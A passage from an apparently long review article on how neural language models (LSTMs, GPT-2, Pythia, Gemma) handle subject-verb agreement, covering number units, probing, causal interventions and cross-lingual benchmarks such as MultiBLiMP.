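| Correct for both versions of the subject | 68.2% | 0% |

The unrestricted model scored well in the first row because it identified the verb from the verb's own noisy vector. When that vector gave no clue, the model did no better than chance, so the first row alone does not show that it had mastered agreement. The leave-one-out model had no access to the vector, so it had to use the subject or other words.

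The leave-one-out model's success depended heavily on the distance between subject and verb. The next table shows how often it was correct for both versions of the subject, averaged over templates with singular or plural intervening nouns. Distance is counted in word pieces, which are usually whole words, so the verb in "the key near the cabinets is" comes four positions after the subject.

| Intervening nouns | Positions from subject to verb | Highest noise | Lowest noise |
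|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 49.6% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 31.3% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 10.5% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 7 | 19.9% | 72.7% |
| 2 | 11 | 7.8% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 17 | 2.3% | 19.5% |

Random guessing would get both versions right 25 percent of the time, so at 17 positions the model showed no sign of following the subject. Attention gives the model a one-step path to the subject at every distance, so path length can't explain the decline. But the longer templates also differ in wording, and noise in the surrounding words makes the task harder than an ordinary agreement test.

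Wald found no consistent difference between templates in which the intervening nouns originally matched the subject and those in which they were attractors. This is unsurprising, because changing the subject's number turns a matching noun into an attractor and vice versa. Every pair in the test that has an intervening noun therefore includes one sentence of each kind.

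## How do networks store and use number internally?

Accuracy scores show which verb a network predicts, but different internal processes could produce the same score. Researchers have therefore recorded the activity of individual units, trained small models to predict grammatical number from that activity, and changed parts of networks to see whether the predicted verb changes.

### Four units in the 2016 network

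In the 2016 number prediction network, the first principal component of the word vectors (their main direction of variation) separated singular from plural nouns. To see how the network chose between nouns, Linzen and colleagues recorded its 50 hidden units word by word on fragments such as "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". As the agreement rule requires, Unit 1 kept the number of "toys" after "of", but reset at "that" and then took on the number of "boy".

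They also tracked the units' activations as the network read "the houses of the man from the office across the street" and the same fragment with "that" in place of "of".

| Unit | What its activation followed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the current word was inside a relative clause |
| 1 | The noun that the next verb should agree with, but only in short fragments |
| 27 | The most recent noun, with a reset at the edge of each noun phrase |
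| 46 | The subject of the main clause |

As the network gradually returned to predicting a plural in the version with "that", Unit 1's activation shifted too, as if the relative clause had ended. Unit 0 still marked the clause correctly, so the network had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

These observations come from plots of a few units on constructed sentences. A unit can track the subject's number without affecting the prediction. Linzen and colleagues said their analysis was only a start.

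### Reading number with a diagnostic classifier

Plots of single units also miss information that is spread over many units, but a diagnostic classifier can detect it. This is a small model trained to predict a property, such as number, from another network's hidden states. Researchers run the trained network over some sentences without changing its weights, save its hidden state h at each word and label each state with the number of the sentence's main verb. They then train the classifier on these labeled states. In its simplest form, the classifier is a logistic regression like the one at the end of the 2016 network, P(plural) = σ(w · h + b). If it does well on new sentences, the hidden states must contain information about number.

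Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied this method, which they credit to Hupkes and colleagues, in *Under the Hood*. They studied the English LSTM language model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units, and trained separate classifiers on each layer's hidden state, cell state and three gates. The second layer's cell state was the most informative. The classifier trained on it identified the verb's number with 91 percent accuracy in sentences where the language model preferred the correct verb, and 65 percent where the model preferred the wrong one.

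To find out when the network's number information became wrong, they used sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb three words after the attractor. They trained one classifier for each word position and tested it at all the others. The classifiers for the subject and the verb worked poorly at other positions, while those for the words in between mostly worked at each other's positions. The network apparently stores number in one form at the subject and then converts it to a more stable form.

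In sentences where the network got agreement wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below chance. They were probably detecting the attractor's number, which had replaced the subject's weakly stored number. Giulianelli and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, but a loss alone would leave accuracy near chance.

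### Correcting the hidden state

Giulianelli and colleagues next used the classifiers to change what the network did. They stopped it just after the subject, compared the classifier's prediction with the correct number, and adjusted the hidden state and cell state to reduce the error. For a classifier of the form above, with the usual training loss, the adjustment is

h_new = h − η (p − t) w

where p is the predicted probability of a plural, t is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η sets the size of the step. They chose η = 0.5. If the subject is "keys" and p is only 0.4, the formula adds 0.3w to the hidden state, which moves it towards "plural". The network then reads the rest of the sentence as usual.

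After "an official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". The adjustment lowered the log probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and barely changed that of "suggests", which went from −5.75 to −5.69.

Accuracy on the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent for the originals and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent for the nonce versions. That is three more correct sentences out of only 41 originals, and about 18 more out of 369 nonce versions.

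The method provides evidence about cause and effect. The change at the subject affected the verb several words later, so the classifier had found a direction in the hidden state that the network itself uses. The method can't improve a language model in ordinary use, because someone has to supply the correct number.

### Two units for number

Lakretz and colleagues looked for the individual units responsible in the same English network. They removed each of its 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero, then retested the network on template sentences. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 damaged agreement with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 damaged agreement with singular ones. The table gives accuracies, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

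| Words before the verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

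Removing a single unit lowered the network's accuracy to about chance when an attractor came between the subject and the verb. On the 2016 test sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

The gates of the two units behave much like the invented gate values in the first section's example of an LSTM cell. The input gate opens at a subject of the right number and then closes, which protects the stored number from the attractor. Unlike in the example, the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with noun compounds, in which the second noun determines the number.

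Ten other units in the second layer store only the number of the latest noun. These short-range units explain why the network still handles "the boy greets" without unit 988. They may also cause attraction errors by outweighing units 776 and 988. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that those two units almost always had the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb.

That observation is hard to reconcile with the finding by Giulianelli and colleagues that errors in the same network begin when it stores the subject's number poorly. The results may differ because their classifiers took a whole layer as input, including the short-range units.

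### A unit that follows the sentence's structure

To find out what keeps the input gate closed at an attractor, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntax. They trained a regression model to predict, from the network's hidden state, how many phrases were open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count climbs to six at "teachers" and drops to two at "are". They chose the words so that the count didn't simply rise with position in the sentence. The model accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the count.

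Unit 1150 was one of the units that contributed most. Its activity stayed high from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them, and dropped right after the main verb.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units:

- Forget gate: f = σ(… + w_f h₁₁₅₀), where w_f is strongly positive
- Input gate: i = σ(… + w_i h₁₁₅₀), where w_i is strongly negative

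Suppose the other terms add up to 0 and unit 1150 contributes +4 to the forget gate and −4 to the input gate. The forget gate is then at 0.98 and the input gate at 0.02, so the cell keeps its content and new nouns barely change it. After the verb, unit 1150's activity becomes negative. If its contributions also change sign, the two gates swap values and the cell can store the number of another subject.

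Removing all the syntax-tracking units at once made the network less accurate on sentences with an intervening noun. But only units 776 and 988 reliably reduced its accuracy to chance when removed individually, so the gates probably don't depend on unit 1150 alone. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial rules can't fully explain the network's agreement. The evidence for this is stronger than accuracy scores could provide, because a network that only remembered the first noun would not need a unit that tracks the sentence's structure.

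### One memory, two subjects

A network with only one place to store grammatical number over a long distance should fail when it has to store the number of two nouns at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", "avoids" agrees with "son" and "loves" agrees with "girl". The number of "son" should occupy the long-range units when the network reads "girl". The network should therefore get "avoids" right and "loves" wrong, although "avoids" is further from its subject.

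They first checked that the mechanism wasn't specific to one network by examining the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues and 19 others that they trained from different random starting weights. In sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance. Removing more reduced it to about 10 percent, because the damaged networks nearly always chose the singular. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate behaviour as in English. In seven of these, a single unit stored both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative. A similarly small set of units carried grammatical gender from a noun to a later adjective.

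As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the model got the inner verb wrong more often than right. The top number unit held the outer subject's number throughout, including at the inner verb. The model did better than chance on the inner verb of "the son that the boy observes avoids", where the short-range units can help because "boy" is next to "observes". It made almost no errors on "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", where the first dependency ends before the second begins.

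The errors alone would be weak evidence for this explanation, because GPT-2 also does badly on such inner verbs even though it can attend directly to both subjects. Recordings of the LSTM's number unit make the case much stronger.

Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may explain why so few units do this job. Each gate controls one cell, so the network can easily protect a simple feature like number by storing it in a single cell. They didn't test this explanation. One test would be to look for number units in a network without gates.

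### Swapping the subject in a transformer

Transformers have no memory cells, so researchers had to look elsewhere for number. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used a form of causal intervention. They changed the subject's number, recorded the model's internal activations, and then copied one part of the changed activations into a run with the original sentence.

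| Run | P(is) | P(are) | P(are) / P(is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.005 | 0.050 | 10 |
| The key to the cabinets, with one neuron set to its value for "keys" | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

Swapping the subject multiplies the ratio by 40. The total effect is the relative change:

10 / 0.25 − 1 = 39

For the neuron, the same calculation gives the indirect effect:

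0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1

The last run started out the same as the first except for the neuron, so the neuron must have caused the change. A diagnostic classifier can't provide this kind of causal evidence without a further intervention.

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 on 300 sentence beginnings for each construction. When the subject stood right before the verb, total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. Adverbs between the subject and verb raised the effect, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases with another noun lowered the effect. Larger models didn't have larger effects, even though they tend to choose the correct verb more often.

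When the subject and verb were adjacent, the indirect effects of the most influential neurons grew towards the top layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, these effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 has two mechanisms, similar to the LSTM's short-range and long-range units. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. If the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. Otherwise, attention has to move it there.

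Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, had the same two patterns. XLNet, which learns by predicting words in many different orders, had only one. In GPT-2, constructions with similar syntax tended to share more of their important neurons.

### Circuits made of interpretable features

A list of important neurons doesn't explain much if each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to get more interpretable units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as

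x = Σ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any one word. For instance, one feature might be active only on plural nouns. The error ε is whatever the features don't capture.

Marks and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that produces a behaviour, in Pythia-70M, a transformer with 70 million parameters. Running the model for every feature would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate the effect of swapping the subject. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison somewhat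 favours the feature circuit, because a single error term can contain a lot of information.

For sentences like "the athlete that the managers like", they found two routes from the subject to the verb. In one, features that detect the subject's number directly promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number information to the end of the phrase. These boundary features work similarly to unit 1150 in the LSTM. The model handled relative clauses and prepositional phrases in much the same way, but the circuits it used for them overlapped less with its circuits for adjacent subjects and verbs, which agrees with the results from GPT-2.

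Marks and colleagues limited the circuit for relative clauses to 86 parts so that it was small enough to label by hand. This version preserved only 21 percent of the model's preference, so the labels leave out most of what the model does.

### Circuits in several languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 brings the subject's number to the position before the verb. It writes the number along a single direction, and neurons in later layers read it. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

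They then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output while the model read Spanish sentences. This made the model predict plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. So Gemma 2B represents number in a form that the two languages share. Two related models had a similar head, although in one of them the same change fully reversed the verb only for plural subjects.

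Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. For each language, they measured how much each attention head helped restore the right verb form after a change of pronoun. The models used similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads they used for languages without such changes, like Chinese, had less in common with these. English was in between, and resembled the inflecting languages more in the third person singular, where the verb takes "-s".

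The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the verb form came right after the pronoun. The results therefore concern how models choose a verb ending. They don't show whether models find a distant subject the same way in every language.

### Number can be readable before the model uses it

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, has its own weights, so it may read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose that one entry of a hidden state is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the rest of the network gives that entry a weight of zero. A probe could read the number perfectly even though the entry would have no effect on the verb. Similarly, *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports that the states of a Basque network largely contained the information it needed even when it predicted the wrong word ending.

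In November 2026, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues tracked an agreement probe over the training of Pythia-410M in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They used sentences with one to four attractors from the 2016 corpus. The probe read the model's state at the last word before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural.

A probe can score well by memorising which answer goes with which word. To allow for this, the researchers trained a second probe on a control task, in which they gave each possible last word a random label. For example, every fragment ending in "cabinet" might have the label "plural", whatever its subject. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The researchers defined selectivity as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy.

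Selectivity rose fastest around training step 297, while the model's own accuracy on a separate set of agreement sentences rose fastest around step 1,414. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report on ten training runs of the same model. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, whatever the subject. Some information about number was therefore readable well before the model used it to choose verbs.

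The size of the gap is uncertain because the probe could infer the subject's number from the last noun before the verb. Every sentence contained an attractor, so that noun usually had the opposite number from the subject. A classifier that used only the last word was right 84.7 percent of the time, and the probe reached 93 percent after roughly 1,000 steps. The control task doesn't remove this shortcut, because random labels can't reproduce the regular difference between singular and plural nouns. Some of the early rise may therefore come from the last noun's number rather than the subject's.

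Wang and colleagues also asked when training was acting on the probe's direction. They took the gradient of the next-word loss, which shows how a change in the hidden state would affect the loss, and measured the share of the squared gradient along that direction. A random direction in the model's 1,024 dimensions would capture 1/1,024 on average. If the probe's direction captures 4/1,024, four times that average, it scores log₂ 4 = 2. If the control probe's direction captures 2/1,024, it scores 1. The researchers call the difference, here 1, Concept Energy. For agreement, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, too close to the rise in selectivity for them to say which came first. They stress that Concept Energy doesn't show that the model relies on a direction either. Showing that requires an intervention, such as removing the direction and checking whether the verb changes.

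### The circuit keeps changing after the model learns agreement

Yao and colleagues made such interventions throughout training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten runs of Pythia-410M had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent on sentences like "the key to the cabinet is", where a model had to get both the singular and the plural version right. Accuracy ended at 91.7 percent. The parts responsible for agreement kept changing during training. In most runs, the number of neurons needed at the subject fell during the first half of training, and other attention heads took over carrying grammatical number to the verb. In the larger Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information at first, but a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000.

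In the fully trained Pythia-1B, they reduced the main route to that one head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond mainly to plurals. The other eight act just before the verb, where some promote the correct form and others oppose it.

They tested this circuit in two ways, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the wrong verb. In the intact model this averaged 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable. Replacing the circuit's activity with average values reduced it to 0.76:

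(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 78%

So the circuit was responsible for most of the preference. For the other test, they copied the circuit's activity from the sentence with the opposite subject. If the circuit carried all the information about number, this would have reversed the value to −3.48. It actually fell to −2.29:

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 83%

Yao and colleagues identified the circuit using sentences with prepositional phrases, but it had similar effects in sentences with relative clauses and in 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It failed on templates with an added adverb. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and they point out that other heads and neurons also carry information about number.

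*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason to treat the 18 neurons as one good description of how Pythia-1B handles agreement, rather than the only correct one. It describes 75 agreement circuits from five models, extracted using different samples of words. On average, the circuits kept about 90 percent or more of their model's accuracy, but their connections differed from sample to sample, even when the words were equally common. Other sentences might therefore have led to a different set of neurons in Pythia-1B.

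## Do the results hold in other languages?

Most of the evidence so far comes from English, where agreement is fairly simple. An English verb agrees with its subject alone and usually has only two present-tense forms. The subject nearly always comes before the verb and the object after it, so word order helps identify the subject. Nouns don't change form to show which is the subject, though pronouns such as "he" and "him" do. Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs did worse in English than in Italian, Hebrew or Russian, but the English sample was tiny.

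### Basque, where verbs agree with up to three nouns

A Basque verb agrees in number with its subject, direct object and indirect object. In "kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote" ("the cashiers gave the books to the customer"), the auxiliary "dizkiote" marks the subject and direct object as plural and the indirect object as singular. Word order is fairly free, and noun endings show both number and grammatical role.

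| Role of the noun | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a verb that has an object (ergative) | -ak | -ek |
| Direct object, or subject of a verb without one (absolutive) | -a | -ak |
| Indirect object (dative) | -ari | -ei |

The ending "-ak" appears twice, so "pertsonak zuhaitzak ikusten ditu" can mean either that the person sees the trees or that the tree sees the people.

In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers hid one auxiliary verb in each sentence from the Basque Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM to predict, for each of the three roles, whether the verb marked a singular noun, a plural noun or no noun. The network read the sentence in both directions because the nouns can follow the verb. The table gives error rates for the full sentences and for several altered versions.

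| What the network read | Ergative | Absolutive | Dative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 12.9% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| No case endings | 16.2% | 12.2% | 2.7% |
| Endings that show number but not role | 14.0% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Endings only, without the words | 31.0% | 16.3% | 3.0% |
| Only sentences with a single verb | 9.4% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Only sentences without "-ak" | 9.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The 2016 number prediction network had an error rate of 0.83 percent in English, and it was trained on about an eighth as many sentences. The low dative error rate is misleading because only about 3.5 percent of the sentences have an indirect object. A network that always answered "none" would rarely be wrong, and the network tested on datives missed almost half of the indirect objects.

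Removing the case endings doubled the error rate for the absolutive but raised it by only a quarter for the ergative. The network could evidently infer number from other cues, such as certain function words. Hiding only the noun's role made little difference, so the network either hardly used that information or recovered it from the rest of the sentence.

Some of the errors come from missing information, not syntax. Basque speakers often leave out the subject because the verb already shows who it is. When the verb marked a plural ergative "they", 55 percent of the sentences had no word ending in "-ek", the plural ergative ending, so with the verb hidden the network had no such ending to base its prediction on.

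The researchers therefore reversed the task. They left the verb in place, removed the noun endings and trained a network to restore them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of endings it found with the share of its answers that were right, ranged from 65.0 to 85.5 out of 100 depending on the ending. In sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), it scored 84.1 on "-ak" when the noun belonged to the nearest verb and 76.9 when it didn't. This suggests that the network relied partly on nearness, although distances also differed between the two groups.

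*Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) used Basque sentences generated from templates to avoid missing subjects. The tested noun always differed in number from the verb's other nouns. Multilingual transformers averaged 74.1 percent accuracy, and the best reached 92.6 percent. Indirect objects caused the most trouble, probably because they are rare. A Basque treebank has 8,595 subjects but only 1,021 indirect objects. Auxiliaries take completely different forms when there is an indirect object, so a model can't infer these forms from more common sentences.

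The same transformers scored 50.4 percent in Swahili, close to chance. Swahili predicates agree with the subject's noun class, one of 18 categories based on meaning and number, and the test sentences had another noun between the subject and the predicate.

### English with different rules

Basque differs from English in so many ways that comparing the two can't show which differences matter. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) altered English instead. They rearranged the subjects, verbs and objects in newspaper sentences with hand-annotated syntax trees, and added invented endings. They trained LSTMs on about 35,000 of these sentences to predict whether a missing verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

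Agreement with two nouns did not make the task harder. A network that predicted agreement with both the subject and the object had an error rate of 4.3 percent on subjects, compared with 5.3 percent for one that predicted subject agreement alone, and it also did slightly better on objects. Word order made a larger difference, as these accuracies show.

| Word order | Example | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
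| Subject, verb, object | the man eats the apples | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Object, verb, subject | the apples eats the man | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| Verb, subject, object | eats the man the apples | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Object, subject, verb | the apples the man eats | 93.6% | 78.9% |
| Subject, object, verb | the man the apples eats | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Verb, object, subject | eats the apples the man | 89.5% | 84.0% |
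| Random for each sentence | – | 88.6% | 74.1% |

Among the fixed orders, agreement with the subject was hardest when the object stood between the subject and the verb. To find out why, Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on the subject-object-verb language using only sentences without objects. In these sentences the subject is both the first noun and the noun closest to the verb, so the networks could have learned to use either position to find the subject. On sentences with objects, their accuracy was 92.8 percent when the object and subject had the same number and 60.3 percent when they didn't. The networks were biased towards the closest noun, but a network that always chose it would have scored far below 60 percent when the two nouns differed in number.

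Case endings helped much more than any choice of word order. The next table gives accuracy on subjects.

| Word order | No case endings | Endings show number | Endings show number and role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each sentence | 88.6% | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| Verb, object, subject | 89.5% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Object, verb, subject | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Most of the improvement came from endings that showed only number, probably because the researchers attached endings only to the head nouns of subjects and objects. In "the keys to the cabinet", "keys" would get an ending and "cabinet" would not, so even a number-only ending would identify the right noun. In a language such as Russian, "cabinet" would have a case ending too. Real case systems therefore probably help less than the endings in this experiment did.

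### The same sentences in five languages

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, compared real languages under conditions as equal as they could make them. Linguists who spoke the languages rebuilt seven of Marvin and Linzen's English constructions in French, German, Hebrew and Russian. The researchers trained LSTM language models on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each language, and a multilingual model on all five languages together. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the single-language models before the slash and the multilingual model after it.

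| Construction | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb next to subject | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96 | 95 / 96 | 91 / 75 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63 / 61 | 74 / 63 | 89 / 82 | 88 / 82 | 76 / 61 |
| Across "that love the skater" | 60 / 63 | 71 / 70 | 94 / 74 | 91 / 84 | 88 / 86 |
| Across "that the parents love" | 55 / 52 | 52 / 52 | 81 / 74 | 56 / 54 | 60 / 57 |
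| Average of all seven constructions | 77 / 74 | 83 / 78 | 90 / 81 | 88 / 81 | 85 / 76 |

The broad pattern from English held in the other languages. All the single-language models did well when the subject and verb were adjacent, and all but the German one performed close to chance when a relative clause with its own subject came between them.

The multilingual model did worse in every language despite training on five times as much text. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the languages interfered with each other. But the multilingual model may have been too small, since it had the same number of hidden units as the others and the researchers had chosen its settings for a single language.

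Without German, accuracy rose from English to French to Russian to Hebrew, the same order as on a standard measure of morphological complexity. With German included, the rank correlation was only 0.4. This is weak evidence of a link, because even if accuracy were unrelated to morphology, there would be a 14 percent chance (17 of the 120 possible rankings) of getting a perfect order after dropping at most one of the five languages.

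The pattern disappeared when the researchers capitalized the first word of each test sentence, which they had originally left in lowercase. This raised average accuracy by 6 points in English and 7 in French but hardly changed it in German or Russian, and Hebrew has no capitals. French now had the highest average, and the correlation fell to 0.2. One explanation is that "The" with a capital almost always starts a sentence, so the noun after it is probably the subject.

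Multilingual BERT showed the opposite relationship, with a correlation of −0.9. Even with the verb right next to its subject, the model scored only 70 percent in Hebrew and 65 percent in Russian, compared with 100 percent in English. Mueller and colleagues suspect that its shared vocabulary and training text favoured languages written in Latin script.

### German transformers

The German results also depend on the model and the test. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (Zaczynska, Feldhus and colleagues, 2020) used 13,002 generated sentences to test two versions of BERT trained on German. The stronger version was 90 percent accurate when a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, and 92 percent accurate when a relative clause with its own subject separated them.

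In Zaczynska and colleagues' test, BERT did much worse when two verbs shared a subject, as in "der Autor redet mit Menschen und verfolgt die Fernsehprogramme" ("the author talks with people and follows the TV programmes"). In the longest sentences of this kind, it chose the right verb for every singular subject but for only about 19 percent of the plural ones. On a similar construction, Mueller and colleagues' German LSTM scored 96 percent and multilingual BERT scored 100 percent, so German grammar can't be the whole explanation. The scoring method may have contributed, because Zaczynska and colleagues gave BERT complete sentences with the verb visible, whereas Mueller and colleagues hid the verb.

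German also allows the object to come first, as in "diese Romane empfahl der Autor" ("the author recommended these novels"), where the article "der" marks the subject. The stronger model scored 80 percent on such sentences and the weaker one 73 percent. Zaczynska and colleagues attribute the stronger model's general lead to more training text, but the weaker model was also a compressed copy of the stronger one.

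### MultiBLiMP and its 101 languages

Writing templates for every language takes experts a lot of time. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the work using treebanks from the Universal Dependencies project and dictionaries of word forms. Their program works in four steps:

- Find a subject and its verb in an annotated sentence.
- Check that the language really requires them to agree.
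- Replace the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.
- Select up to 100 pairs of each type, balancing features such as distance and attractors.

For the second step, the program estimates how often the verb matches the noun:

P(verb is plural | noun is plural, word order)

In Dutch, when the subject comes first, the probability that the verb agrees with it in number is 0.989. In Turkish the probability is 0.161, because a plural subject usually takes a singular verb. A test pair that treated the singular verb as an error would therefore penalise a model for correct Turkish. The program drops a type of agreement if its probability is significantly below 0.9.

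The result was 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 language models from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The largest Llama and Gemma models both averaged 90.2 percent accuracy. Gemma scored 97.1 percent in Basque, well above the 2018 LSTM, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Two of the 2016 findings held in other languages. Attractors made the models less certain of the right verb form, but greater distance between subject and verb did not. Models were also more likely to fail when their vocabulary split the correct verb form into more pieces than the wrong one, a problem unrelated to finding the subject.

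The amount of text available in a language strongly affected accuracy. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) reports results for newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. It groups languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each of six families, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. A token is a word or piece of a word.

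| Web text in the language | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Even Gemma 4 reached only 68.6 percent in the last group, which includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite. These figures may understate the models' ability. Accuracy rose, mostly in languages with little text, when Chen and Jumelet put a line such as "this is a sentence in German" before each test sentence, written in the same language as the sentence. Part of the loss after post-training may also come from presenting the sentences to those models in a chat format.

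A high score on MultiBLiMP doesn't mean a model has mastered a language's grammar. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the benchmark as "fairly simple". *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models on words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as negation. Six models averaged 80.7 percent on it in Slovak, compared with 90.3 percent on MultiBLiMP.

### Morphology, training text or test sentences?

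The altered English sentences are the best evidence that richer morphology helps, because only the endings changed. The effect is hard to isolate in real languages. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) points out that any two languages differ in many ways at once and that there are too few languages to separate the effects statistically.

Small single-language models partly avoid this problem. Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of 125-million-parameter models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in one language. In Northern Sami, which has rich morphology, Goldfish scored 96.9 percent, while the much larger Gemma 3 scored 72.5 percent. Goldfish's score shows that the language can be learned from a modest amount of text, so Gemma's low score is probably due to how little Northern Sami it was trained on.

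Goldfish scored 96.4 percent in English, 96.2 in Finnish, 97.5 in Hungarian, 93.6 in Turkish and 85.9 in Hebrew. These scores show no clear advantage or disadvantage for languages with rich morphology. But each language has its own test sentences, and many have types of agreement that English lacks, so differences of a few points mean little.

General research on language modelling also suggests that training text helps explain the differences between languages. Arnett (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that the performance gap between languages like English and languages like Turkish shrank most when training sets were matched in size, after adjusting for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. A review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), adds that rich morphology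 hurts performance most when a model's vocabulary splits words badly. Neither paper measured agreement, where extra endings can also help by marking the subject.

The evidence suggests that case endings can make the subject easier to find, but that they help today's multilingual models much less than a shortage of training text hurts them. A firmer answer would need matched sentences, as in the five-language test, and equal amounts of training text in many more languages. Even matched sentences can differ in difficulty if a word is common in one language and its translation is rare in another. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) therefore introduces agreement pairs that control for the frequency of both nouns and verbs.

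## Do the models make the same mistakes as people?

People and networks both make more agreement errors when an attractor comes before the verb. Researchers have compared the two in detail, partly to find out whether a network that learns from text can model how people produce and understand sentences.

### Attraction errors in people

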